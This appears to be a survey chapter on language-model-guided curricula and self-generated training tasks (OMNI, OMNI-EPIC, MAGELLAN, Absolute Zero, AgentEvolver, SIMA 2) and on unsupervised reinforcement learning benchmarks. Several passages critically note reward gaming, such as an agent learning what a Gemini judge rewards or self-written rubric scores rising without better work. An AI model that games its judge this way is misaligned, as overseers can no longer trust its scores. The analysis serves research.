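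### How OMNI chooses tasks

In OMNI, a goal-conditioned policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the language model only influences which task it practises next. At regular intervals, OMNI tests the policy on every task and updates the choice of tasks in four steps:

1. It corrects each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate s and a policy that acts at random succeeds at a rate s₀, the corrected rate is p = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time where random actions succeed 40% of the time gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.
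2. It updates two moving averages. The recent average becomes 0.1 times p plus 0.9 times its old value. The gradual average becomes 0.1 times the recent average plus 0.9 times its own old value. It lags behind, so a gap between the two means that the agent's success rate is changing.
3. It passes both averages through the function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)) and takes the absolute difference between the results as the learning progress.
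4. It turns learning progress into sampling weights and multiplies the weight of every task that the language model considers dull by 0.001.

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, where the agent has few successes to learn from. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as progress of 0.18, while a rise from 90% to 95% counts as only 0.006. Without the correction for luck, f would hide progress on tasks that an untrained agent often completes by accident, because their success rates start high. Agents learned fewer tasks when Zhang and colleagues left the correction out.

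The language model's labels depend on what the agent can already do. OMNI labels the task with the highest success rate interesting, then prompts the model to pick out which of the other tasks are dull for an agent that can do this one. It repeats this with the unlabelled task that has the highest success rate until every task has a label. Suppose a robot is making equal progress on "cup on the shelf", "open the drawer" and 98 variations on the cup task. Learning progress alone gives the drawer 1% of the robot's practice. If the model labels the variations dull, each gets 0.001 times the weight of an interesting task, and the drawer's share rises to 1/(2 + 0.098), or about 48%.

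### Two games with a fixed list of tasks

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where players collect materials and make tools. They removed the survival elements and treated 15 of the game's 22 tasks as interesting. They then added 90 dull tasks that repeat the interesting ones, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible tasks. The agent sees the name of its current task and gets a reward of 1 for completing it.

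The table compares OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same share of practice. Each number is the median of ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at it at least 20% of the time.

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks learned, of 105 possible ones | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
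| Average success, all 105 | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| Average success, interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |

Uniform sampling was bound to do badly, because 91% of its practice went to tasks that nobody could complete, so the comparison with learning progress is more informative. OMNI's agent learned about 68 of the 90 dull tasks, against about 46 for the agent that followed learning progress alone, even though OMNI had cut the sampling weights of those tasks to a thousandth. This is probably because a player has to collect wood and stone several times on the way to a harder tool, and so gets better at "collect 5 stone" without practising it as a task. The result is the best evidence in the study that interesting tasks teach skills that carry over to other tasks. But those other tasks belong to the same game, and the agent still practised them occasionally for a reward.

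The researchers also helped the language model by giving GPT-3, the judge in Crafter, three worked examples. One labels "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" dull for an agent that can collect wood, and all 90 dull tasks are repeats of this kind. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own labels in place of GPT-3's. This shows that GPT-3 applied their distinction well, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-3 would have drawn the distinction by itself.

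Zhang and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of dull tasks. One shorter experiment added every pair of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe. OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a simpler test that counts a task as new if its description is unlike earlier ones. This version matched OMNI when the dull tasks were only repeats, but did worse when they included pairs. They suggest that the simpler test overrates a task like "collect wood and stone" because its longer description looks unfamiliar, though an agent that can do both halves has little to learn from it. OMNI also kept its lead in three runs of the original game with survival included.

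The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Each task chained up to five instructions, for a total of 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 judged which were interesting. The agent learned 8 tasks with OMNI, 4 with learning progress and 1 with uniform sampling. OMNI's advantage over learning progress was statistically significant, but its agent's average success rate across all the tasks was still below 1%.

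### A kitchen where GPT-4 writes the tasks

A fixed list of tasks limits what an agent can learn, so Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-4 invent tasks in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulation of a kitchen. GPT-4 receives lists of what the agent does well and what it has tried but can't yet do. It suggests three new tasks at a time and writes each as a sequence of conditions that a program can check, for example that the knife is visible and then that the agent is holding it. In one example, the agent can find an apple, a knife and a potato, and GPT-4 suggests slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

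After a million steps, OMNI's agent had a success rate above 60% on 13 tasks. An agent that chose among randomly generated tasks by learning progress passed 60% on 2, and one that practised random tasks uniformly passed it on none.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on different tasks. They scored each method only on tasks it had already sampled, because the number of possible tasks is infinite. The random generator could combine up to ten conditions, and it produced tasks like breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. GPT-4 deliberately chose tasks at the agent's level. So the gap between 13 and 2 shows that GPT-4 sets tasks this agent can learn, which is useful for training. It doesn't show which agent would do better on a task set by someone else, such as bringing a mug of water.

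Zhang and colleagues could have answered that question by giving all three agents the same list of kitchen tasks, one that none of the methods had produced. They could also have moved the agents to a different kitchen, since the objects in this one never changed place. Their instructions to GPT-4 in BabyAI mention helping the agent "to transfer what it has learned in this environment to other environments", but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a test. In all three settings, the agent also trained on the reward for completing each task, so none of these scores measures performance on an external reward.

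### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

GPT-4's tasks in the kitchen could only involve objects that were already there. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, remove this limit by having language models write the environment too. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed, and repeats this cycle:

1. A language model reads a small group of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one that should be interesting and learnable.
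2. A model writes Python code for a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward function and the conditions that end an episode. If the code produces errors, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. Another check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the model considers it dull.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
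5. A separate piece of generated code checks whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, the model can simplify the task or change the reward and let the agent try again.

Faldor and colleagues started their system with three tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. In one run in which agents were trained, they learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded 1 as dull. After an agent learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with gaps and moving segments, and an agent learned that too. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

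How much these successes mean depends on the generated checks. Fifty people compared the checks' results with their own judgement and agreed in 72.7% of cases. In one published example, the check is looser than the task, which is to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it touches a solid block that stands in for the bin. That may be all this robot could manage, since it can only drive, turn and jump. The example comes from a longer run of 200 rounds without any training, in which Faldor and colleagues assumed that agents could solve every task.

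The OMNI-EPIC paper also counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that agents eventually solved, and that a language model considered interesting compared with those already solved. OMNI-EPIC's count kept rising and was significantly higher than the counts for two reduced versions, one without an archive and one without the request for interesting tasks. The second version was at an obvious disadvantage because the measure counts only interesting tasks.

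The general objection to open-ended systems is that they create, attempt and grade their own tasks. In OMNI-EPIC, language models write the tasks and the success checks, and judge which results are worth counting. If those models favoured spectacular but useless tasks, the score could rise indefinitely. One defence is that no fixed test suits a system meant to go beyond what its designers thought of, and that a measure of novelty is appropriate if the aim is novelty. This defence holds for the claim that OMNI-EPIC keeps inventing different tasks, which Faldor and colleagues support by measuring how widely its task descriptions are spread, but the claim that agents become more capable needs testing on at least a sample of tasks from somewhere else.

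Faldor and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task and state that they provide no evidence that the specialists generalise. An agent that has learned to cross the bridge may be useless at football. They think a single policy trained on all the tasks could become a generalist, and cite the Adaptive Agent Team (2023), which found that a large model trained on a diverse enough set of tasks could handle new tasks of the same general kind. Their laboratory couldn't afford to train a generalist.

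### MAGELLAN: an agent that predicts its own progress

OMNI has to test its agent on every task to measure learning progress, which is impractical when the list of tasks is very long. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has the agent predict its learning progress instead. The agent is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. If the list has no water, the goal is impossible.

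MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's probability of success, C(g), from the outcomes of its last 5,000 attempts. It keeps old versions of this estimator, so it can compute progress without testing the agent:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent's estimate for a goal can change without recent practice on that goal. For example, success at growing carrots also raises the estimate for growing tomatoes. This can't happen when each goal has a separate record. Gaven and colleagues used 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 attempts per goal, while the per-goal method they compared with MAGELLAN keeps a record of up to 100 attempts per goal. Testing each goal even once after every 1,000 training attempts would take 25 times as many attempts as the training itself.

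In this set, 80% of the goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in all four categories: picking things up, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. The researchers gave another method the categories, with all the impossible goals in one group, and it learned faster.

MAGELLAN uses its language model to recognise which goals are similar, and has no component that judges whether they are interesting. Even the ability to recognise similar goals came largely from practice. Before training, the model's internal representation of the goals showed no visible grouping, but after training similar goals lay close together. When Gaven and colleagues froze the representation, so that the agent could use only what the model had learned from text, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

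They also tried goals the agent had never practised, which is closer to a test of transfer. Their table reports the gap between each method's predicted success rate and the agent's actual one, averaged over training. The average gap was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for the version with expert categories and 0.53 for the per-goal method. These numbers measure prediction error rather than the agent's skill, but the per-goal method predicts a success rate of zero for any new goal, so its error equals its agents' actual success rate. That rate was 98% for picking things up, 78% for plants, 34% for herbivores and 0% for carnivores, which those agents had never mastered in training either.

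The agent's skills transferred zero-shot to unfamiliar combinations of objects, but only for kinds of task it had learned. MAGELLAN's agent did master carnivores, but its predictions for new carnivore goals were off by 0.30 on average, mostly because they overestimated how well its skill would transfer.

In another experiment, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the training goals with new ones at ten points and let the agent practise for 50,000 more attempts. With uniform sampling and the per-goal method, the search for useful goals often took so long that the agent got worse. With MAGELLAN, a nearly finished agent kept its high success rate, and one that was still learning the carnivore goals continued to improve. MAGELLAN had no such advantage when the agent had stopped making progress on anything. This experiment resembles a fine-tuning test, except that the new goals came from the same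 four categories. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled setting to the real world.

### Whose goals are they?

If the agent is the whole system, including the language model, OMNI selects its own goals and counts as autotelic. If the agent is only the policy that acts, then GPT-4 is its tutor, and is in fact prompted to "act as a mentor". The policy's success rates influence which task is chosen, but the policy can't reject a task. In MAGELLAN, the choice depends on the agent's own record, and copies of a single language model both act and predict.

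Human taste could also explain why OMNI does well on tests that people design. The 15 interesting tasks in Crafter are goals that the game's designer chose for human-like play, and a model trained on human writing will tend to favour such goals. OMNI's advantage would then come from guessing well which tasks would be tested. That might satisfy an owner who wants a useful robot, since a robot that practises what people care about is more likely to have practised what they ask for. But it would be little evidence of whether the robot can handle a request that no one would think to write about, like sorting a drawer of screws by thread.

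In Crafter, the agent also improved at the dull tasks that the model had marked to be skipped, which counts against this explanation. An experiment with synonyms supports it. Zhang and colleagues added tasks such as "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these dull, as a person would, but the agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks in total, compared with 302 for learning progress alone, though it still led by 66 to 53 on the interesting tasks and their synonyms. When the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent saw synonyms as unrelated tasks, OMNI's total rose to 393.

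## Do language models that write their own training tasks improve on outside benchmarks?

OMNI and MAGELLAN mostly tested their agents in the games where those agents had practised. Since 2025, several research teams have tested language models more strictly. A model writes its own tasks, attempts them and learns from the results, and the researchers then score it on published benchmarks that other people wrote. If the model has not trained on the benchmark, this is a zero-shot test on an external reward.

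The scheme builds on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a standard way to teach language models to reason. The model answers a question, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and the model earns a reward if they match. People normally have to collect the questions and correct answers. *LongZero* (2026) describes a line of work in which the model also supplies the questions. Some of these systems check answers by running code, and others pair a model that sets problems with one that solves them, much like Alice and Bob in asymmetric self-play.

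### Practice in Python

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model as both proposer and solver, with short Python programs as the material. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
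- **Induction.** Given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It also has to work on inputs the solver hasn't seen.

Suppose a program reverses a list and drops the last item. For the input [1, 2, 3], the answer to the deduction task is [3, 2]. In the abduction task, the solver sees [3, 2] and can answer [1, 2, 3] or [9, 2, 3], because Python runs the program on the answer and checks that the output is [3, 2].

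The proposer writes the programs and inputs, and Python supplies the outputs. The system throws out programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. To keep the tasks varied, the system gives the proposer a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues started the collection with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

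The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success over several attempts at the task:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

Zhao and colleagues explain that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The formula actually pays most for the hardest task that the solver manages at least once, but the proposer can't count on that one success. If the solver makes n attempts and succeeds at each with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

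(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the reward is 0.10 for a task that the solver gets right 90% of the time, 0.65 for one it gets right 25% of the time, and 0.07 for one it gets right 1% of the time. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts, that figure would be about 5%, so the number of attempts also affects how hard the practice becomes.

*Absolute Zero* describes the proposer as maximising learning progress, but the reward measures difficulty and has the same weakness as GoalGAN's filter. A yes-or-no program too long for the model to follow would give the proposer an average reward of about 0.50 from the solver's lucky guesses. The ban on random programs doesn't exclude this program, which gives the same answer on every run.

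### Scores against models trained on human tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which had supplied training tasks. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. "Plain" is the ordinary pretrained model, "Coder" has had extra pretraining on code, and "Instruct" has already been trained to follow instructions. The last column averages the coding and maths scores.

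| Starting model | Reinforcement learning on | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | nothing | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Plain | 8,500 human maths tasks | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Plain | 57,000 human maths tasks | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Plain | its own tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coder | nothing | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | 22,000 human coding tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coder | its own tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
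| Instruct | nothing | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Instruct | 12,000 human coding tasks | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The Coder model trained on its own tasks scored 50.4, beating the best model trained on human tasks by 1.8 points, but the two began from different models. Among models that began from Plain, the one trained on 57,000 human tasks beat the one trained on its own tasks, also by 1.8 points, while among those that began from Coder, training on its own tasks won by a wide margin. The gaps between the top models are fairly small, since one more correct answer on a year's AIME, a maths contest with 30 questions, raises a model's overall average by about 0.3 points.

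More surprisingly, practice on self-written coding tasks improved maths by 10.9 points for Plain and 15.2 for Coder. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average maths gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human coding tasks. Four of the six started from Instruct, which already scored 37.0 in maths and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Coder still gained three to four times as much from self-written tasks.

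What the models learned is less clear. After training on its own tasks, Plain scores 46.8, almost exactly Instruct's starting score. The training may therefore have partly drawn out an ability the pretrained model already had, for instance by teaching it to write out its steps before answering. The models wrote longer answers as training went on, and Zhao and colleagues saw them working step by step and by trial and error. Drawing out an existing ability would still be useful, but it is different from learning new mathematics by writing programs.

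The results also depend on the model. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, and the smallest appeared to stop improving on tasks like those it practised. For Llama 3.1, a model from another family, training on self-written tasks raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, and training on human-written maths tasks raised it to 20.5.

"Zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, and the engineers chose the three kinds of task and wrote the prompts. The system checks answers by running Python, which makes it hard for the solver to earn reward for a wrong answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally produced chains of thought they found concerning, and they call for work on safety-aware training.

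### When the model also supplies the answers

Most questions don't come with a program that can check them. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a challenger writes questions for a solver, and the two improve together. This raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

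*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" because the model generates both the questions and the answers. Its own method also has a challenger write questions for a solver, but it shows the challenger some human-written examples. The solver practises on medium-difficulty questions, both human-written and generated.

A model with no outside answers to check against can treat its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes seven independent attempts. If it is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, so training on the majority answer should help. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, and training makes the model more confident in its mistakes. A proposer that looks for hard questions will tend to find ones the model usually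 gets wrong.

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model became less accurate when trained on its own answers. The researchers first trained the model on labelled examples, then had it produce seven chains of reasoning for each unlabelled one. They trained it on the consensus answers, generated new answers with the updated model and repeated the process. They suggest that a small model produces seven very similar chains, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, and each round reinforces the early mistakes.

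By contrast, in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's self-made labels became steadily more accurate over three rounds of maths training while the selected questions got harder. Both studies used existing questions, so they isolate the effect of self-made answers. The outcome probably depends on whether the model starts out mostly right and whether the researchers filter its answers well. A model that also writes its own questions has to meet both conditions while the questions keep changing.

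*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent splits a task into subtasks it invents and hands each one to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the agent writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for success, which it later uses to score the copy's work. An untrained agent's criteria didn't match real success, and using its scores as rewards helped little and inconsistently.

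Training the agent to write better rubrics is risky because the same network writes the criteria and does the work. If both learned from the reward for the whole task, rubric scores could rise without any improvement in the work. Lyu and colleagues therefore run each subtask several times during rubric training and have an outside program or judge mark which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a success and a failure, the penalty is

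max(0, δ − s_success + s_failure)

where s is the rubric's score and δ is the gap they want between the two. If δ is 0.2 and the rubric gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.2. With trained rubrics, the agent beat strong earlier methods by 5.38 points on one benchmark and 13.14 on another. Its own scores also worked better as a reward for the subtasks than the outside judge's did, but they needed that judge to become accurate in the first place.

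### Exploring a set of apps before training

A language model that works with software has to find out what the software can do before it can set itself sensible tasks. Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, start with an environment that has states and actions but no reward, and with a set of target tasks that the agent doesn't know. Their system explores, writes tasks, and trains the agent on rewards from a language model:

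1. A language model explores the software. It tries things broadly for three steps, then follows up what it finds for another 17 or 27. The designers set its output to be fairly random so that it tries unusual actions.
2. A language model turns the record into a task and extracts a *reference solution* from the steps taken.
3. An agent replays each reference solution, and the system drops the task if the solution fails. It also removes tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.
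4. The agent in training attempts the tasks, and a language model scores each attempt by comparing it with the reference solution.

Suppose the explorer opens a music app and deletes the duplicate songs from a playlist. The task becomes "remove the duplicates from my playlist", and the system already has a worked answer. Because the exploration comes first, the task can be well beyond what the agent in training can do.

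Zhai and colleagues tested agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters on AppWorld and BFCL v3, benchmarks in which an agent completes tasks by making a series of calls to software tools. They compared training on the system's tasks with training on tasks from the benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Training tasks | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
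|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 29.8 | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| From the benchmark | 16.1 | 58.8 | 46.1 | 68.6 |
| Written by the system | 23.2 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Both | 21.8 | 65.3 | 48.4 | 73.0 |
| Written by the system for the other benchmark | 1.2 | 36.1 | 22.9 | 56.0 |

On AppWorld, training on the system's tasks worked nearly as well as training on the benchmark's own tasks, and better for the smaller agent. On BFCL, it scored eight to ten points lower. Training on both sets together gave better results than the benchmark's tasks alone in every comparison. These results support the claim that self-written tasks can replace much of the human work.

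The last row shows how far the skills carry over to other software. Zhai and colleagues emphasise that the larger agent scored 56.0 on BFCL after practising for AppWorld, only 4.3 points below its score after practising for BFCL itself. Practising for BFCL gave that agent about a fifth of the gain on AppWorld that AppWorld practice did, and gave the smaller agent no gain there. So some of what the agents learned was general, but much of it seems to have been knowledge of particular tools.

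In AgentEvolver, larger models do most of what the agent is supposed to do for itself. Qwen-Plus explores the software and writes the tasks, and Qwen3-235B, which has about 17 to 34 times as many parameters as the agents in training, judges the attempts. People write an *environment profile*, a list of the things in the software and what one can do with them. They also supply user preferences, which here called for hard tasks involving two things, three of their attributes and three operations. This comes close to describing the benchmark in advance, although it doesn't reveal the test tasks themselves.

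The judge matters as much as the tasks. When Zhai and colleagues used a naive judge, the agent hardly improved, even on good tasks. Scoring rules helped, and the reference solutions brought the result close to that of training on human data. They also had a language model label every step of an attempt good or bad. Adding these labels to the score for the whole attempt improved the agents, but the labels alone did worse than the score alone (35.7 against 41.3 for the smaller agent on development tasks). A judge can apparently label many steps good in an attempt that fails.

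### Gemini as task setter and judge in a game

The SIMA Team (2025) tried a similar scheme in three-dimensional video games with SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly came from people. The team then tested whether SIMA 2 could keep learning without human demonstrations in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had never played.

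One copy of Gemini watches the game and sets tasks that the agent can probably do from where it is. Another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The team tuned the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts.

In the first ASKA experiment, the agent practised a fixed set of human-chosen tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them, but it eventually scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players. This shows that the agent can improve from its own attempts, but it isn't an outside test, because the agent was tested on the same tasks it had practised. The same model also supplied both the reward and the final score,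 so the agent could have raised its score by learning what that model rewards without getting better at the game.

The second experiment is stronger because its outcome doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment. Gemini set the training tasks, and the team then told the resulting agent, step by step, to work through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to advance. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. However, the team had prompted Gemini to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, and had given it the agent's evaluation results so that it could work on weak points such as the crafting menu. The training tasks were therefore chosen with considerable knowledge of the test.

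The two experiments don't show whether Gemini's tasks are better than human ones, because the team did not test the agent trained on the fixed human task set on the technology tree. A fair comparison would give both agents the same amount of practice and the same final test.

The team also let the agent practise navigation tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds, and tested it in natural scenes. It improved on most of the new tasks, though Gemini again did the scoring. These results depend heavily on human play. In a separate test, Gemini Flash-Lite without training on game data completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

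### Gains that level off

Repeated rounds of self-training usually help less each time. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), a model generated its own data for learning to use tools over three rounds of 10,000 queries each. Every round improved its scores, but by less than the one before. The researchers suggest that once the model becomes confident, it learns little more from its own data. AgentEvolver's agents improved quickly with the first 100 self-written tasks and more slowly as the number rose to 500.

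*RemoteZero* (2026) points to a limited supply of training material as the main cause of slowing gains. In six rounds of training without human labels, a model for reasoning about geographical images went from 63.19% to 71.29% on the test set, but the sixth round added only 0.52 points. When the researchers supplied new data in later rounds, the model kept improving. *RemoteZero*'s system doesn't write its own questions. In a system that does, the supply grows only if the proposer keeps finding new kinds of task, which is why Zhao and colleagues instruct theirs to avoid repeating itself and Zhai and colleagues delete near-duplicates. Those measures catch tasks that look alike, but they may not catch different-looking tasks that need the same skill.

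### Exploration or practice material?

Absolute Zero fits the definition of an autotelic agent fairly well, since one model sets goals, pursues them and learns from whether it reached them, which is checked by running Python. Its deduction tasks also resemble curiosity about the environment. The solver predicts what a program will return, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the prediction is often wrong, similar to the prediction-error reward in the Atari experiments. But the proposer gets no reward if the solver never predicts the output correctly, and the model isn't trying to learn anything about Python beyond what makes a good exercise.

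AgentEvolver uses a separate model to explore unfamiliar software, then gives the finished exercises to the agent in training. The exploring model's curiosity consists of instructions and a random element. In SIMA 2, the agent acts in a game it doesn't know, but Gemini chooses its tasks.

Both systems also discourage the agent from exploring. AgentEvolver's judge gives zero to an attempt that includes unjustified steps unrelated to the task, and SIMA 2's judge marks down unnecessary actions. A household robot trained this way would lose reward for opening a cupboard on its way to the sink, even if it found the clean mugs there. These penalties make sense for an assistant that should do what it is asked, but they are an odd way to train an agent to explore. When the SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with people new to the games, the agent tended to fail because it explored badly, whereas the people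 tended to run out of time.

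## How much does exploration without reward help when a new reward arrives?

The language models in these experiments had learned from a vast amount of human writing before they set themselves any tasks, so it is hard to say how much their own practice added. Simulated robots allow a cleaner test because their networks start out random. Researchers can let them explore without external reward and then compare them with a robot that never explored.

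Laskin and colleagues built the standard test of this kind, with up to 2 million steps of exploring followed by 100,000 steps with the reward. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a quadruped has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm called Jaco has to reach four positions. Laskin and colleagues ran eight exploration methods with the same learning algorithm, ten times per task, so that the methods differed only in their intrinsic reward. They would consider the benchmark solved when an agent scored nearly 100% of what it could reach by training for 2 million steps with the reward.

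### Eight explorers, twelve tasks

No method came close. The best reached 40–70%, and exploring first didn't always help. When the agents received exact positions and joint angles, an agent trained only on the 100,000 rewarded steps did about as well as most of the agents that had explored first. When they received camera images, the agent that hadn't explored did much worse, so exploration helps partly by training a network to turn images into useful numbers.

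The table shows scores for agents learning from images, on two tasks per body. It covers two knowledge-based methods (disagreement and random network distillation), one data-based method (ProtoRL) and one competence-based method (DIAYN). The reference scores in the second column come from a later paper on the same benchmark, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022).

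| Task | 2 million steps with the reward | No exploration | Disagreement | Random network distillation | ProtoRL | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 984 | 212 | 552 | 389 | 467 | 298 |
| Walker run | 796 | 41 | 154 | 133 | 87 | 45 |
| Quadruped stand | 920 | 309 | 305 | 561 | 290 | 426 |
| Quadruped run | 888 | 156 | 143 | 284 | 137 | 190 |
| Jaco, bottom left | 193 | 23 | 106 | 39 | 21 | 7 |
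| Jaco, bottom right | 203 | 23 | 90 | 47 | 28 | 9 |

Disagreement scored more than twice as high as the fresh agent at standing on two legs and about four times as high with the arm, but it did not help the quadruped. DIAYN helped the quadruped but scored below the fresh agent with the arm. Results also varied a good deal within the groups. APT, the other data-based method, scored below the fresh agent on all eight walker and quadruped tasks.

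Competence-based methods lagged overall, and none of them had the best average score on any task. This matters here because they are the closest of the three groups to autotelic agents. Laskin and colleagues blame the small number of skills these methods can represent. DIAYN gives the agent one of 16 skill codes and trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the code from the state. The agent's reward is

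r = log q(w | s) + log 16

where q(w | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code w. If it guesses at random, the reward is 0. If it is always right, the reward is log 16, or about 2.77, and the agent can't earn any more. A walker could therefore get nearly the maximum by lying on the floor in 16 recognisably different poses, and it would learn nothing about walking.

Laskin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this problem did not show up in earlier tests because their simulators ended the episode when the robot fell over, which pushed the agent towards skills that kept it upright. Episodes in this benchmark have a fixed length. One of their results fits this hypothesis. APS, another competence-based method, had the best score on all four quadruped tasks after only 100,000 steps of exploring from exact positions. It scored 664 at walking, and no other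 method scored above 265. Its lead had gone by 2 million steps.

Longer exploration often failed to help other methods too. In 9 of 18 comparisons, scores stayed flat or fell as agents explored for longer, which Laskin and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest drawback of these methods. One likely cause is that a novelty reward keeps changing. The household robot gets a high reward for looking inside a cupboard on Monday and none on Friday, but its policy receives the same input both days, so it can't distinguish them. The robot may also lose its exploring habits soon after the new reward arrives, before it has learned what earns that reward.

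*Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix both problems by having the agent retrieve similar moments from its memory at each step, along with what happened next, and use them as extra input. Added to random network distillation, this method scored 86% on the benchmark, averaged over the middle half of the runs. The paper reports that this was the best result for any method without a world model.

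### Keeping a world model

In the experiments of Laskin and colleagues, an agent transferred its actor (the policy), its critic (a network that estimates how much future reward a state will bring) and the network that processes images. It had trained all three on an intrinsic reward that disappears when the real task arrives. Rajeswar and colleagues instead emphasized keeping a world model, because its predictions remain valid when the reward changes.

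They first combined a range of exploration methods with Dreamer, the world-model agent underlying Plan2Explore. Longer exploration now helped every group of methods, including the competence-based ones. They then tried keeping or discarding each part of the agent:

- **World model.** Keeping it gave the largest improvement.
- **Critic.** Keeping it consistently made things worse. A household robot's critic might value the back of the cupboard because it was once unfamiliar, which is no help to an owner who wants a mug in the sink.
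- **Actor.** Keeping it helped the walker a little and the quadruped a lot, because those tasks pay something at almost every step. It harmed the arm, which earns a reward only near its target and had learned to move far from where it started.

They therefore always keep the world model and discard the critic, but keep the actor only for the walker and quadruped. This requires a little outside knowledge, since someone has to specify whether the new reward is frequent or rare.

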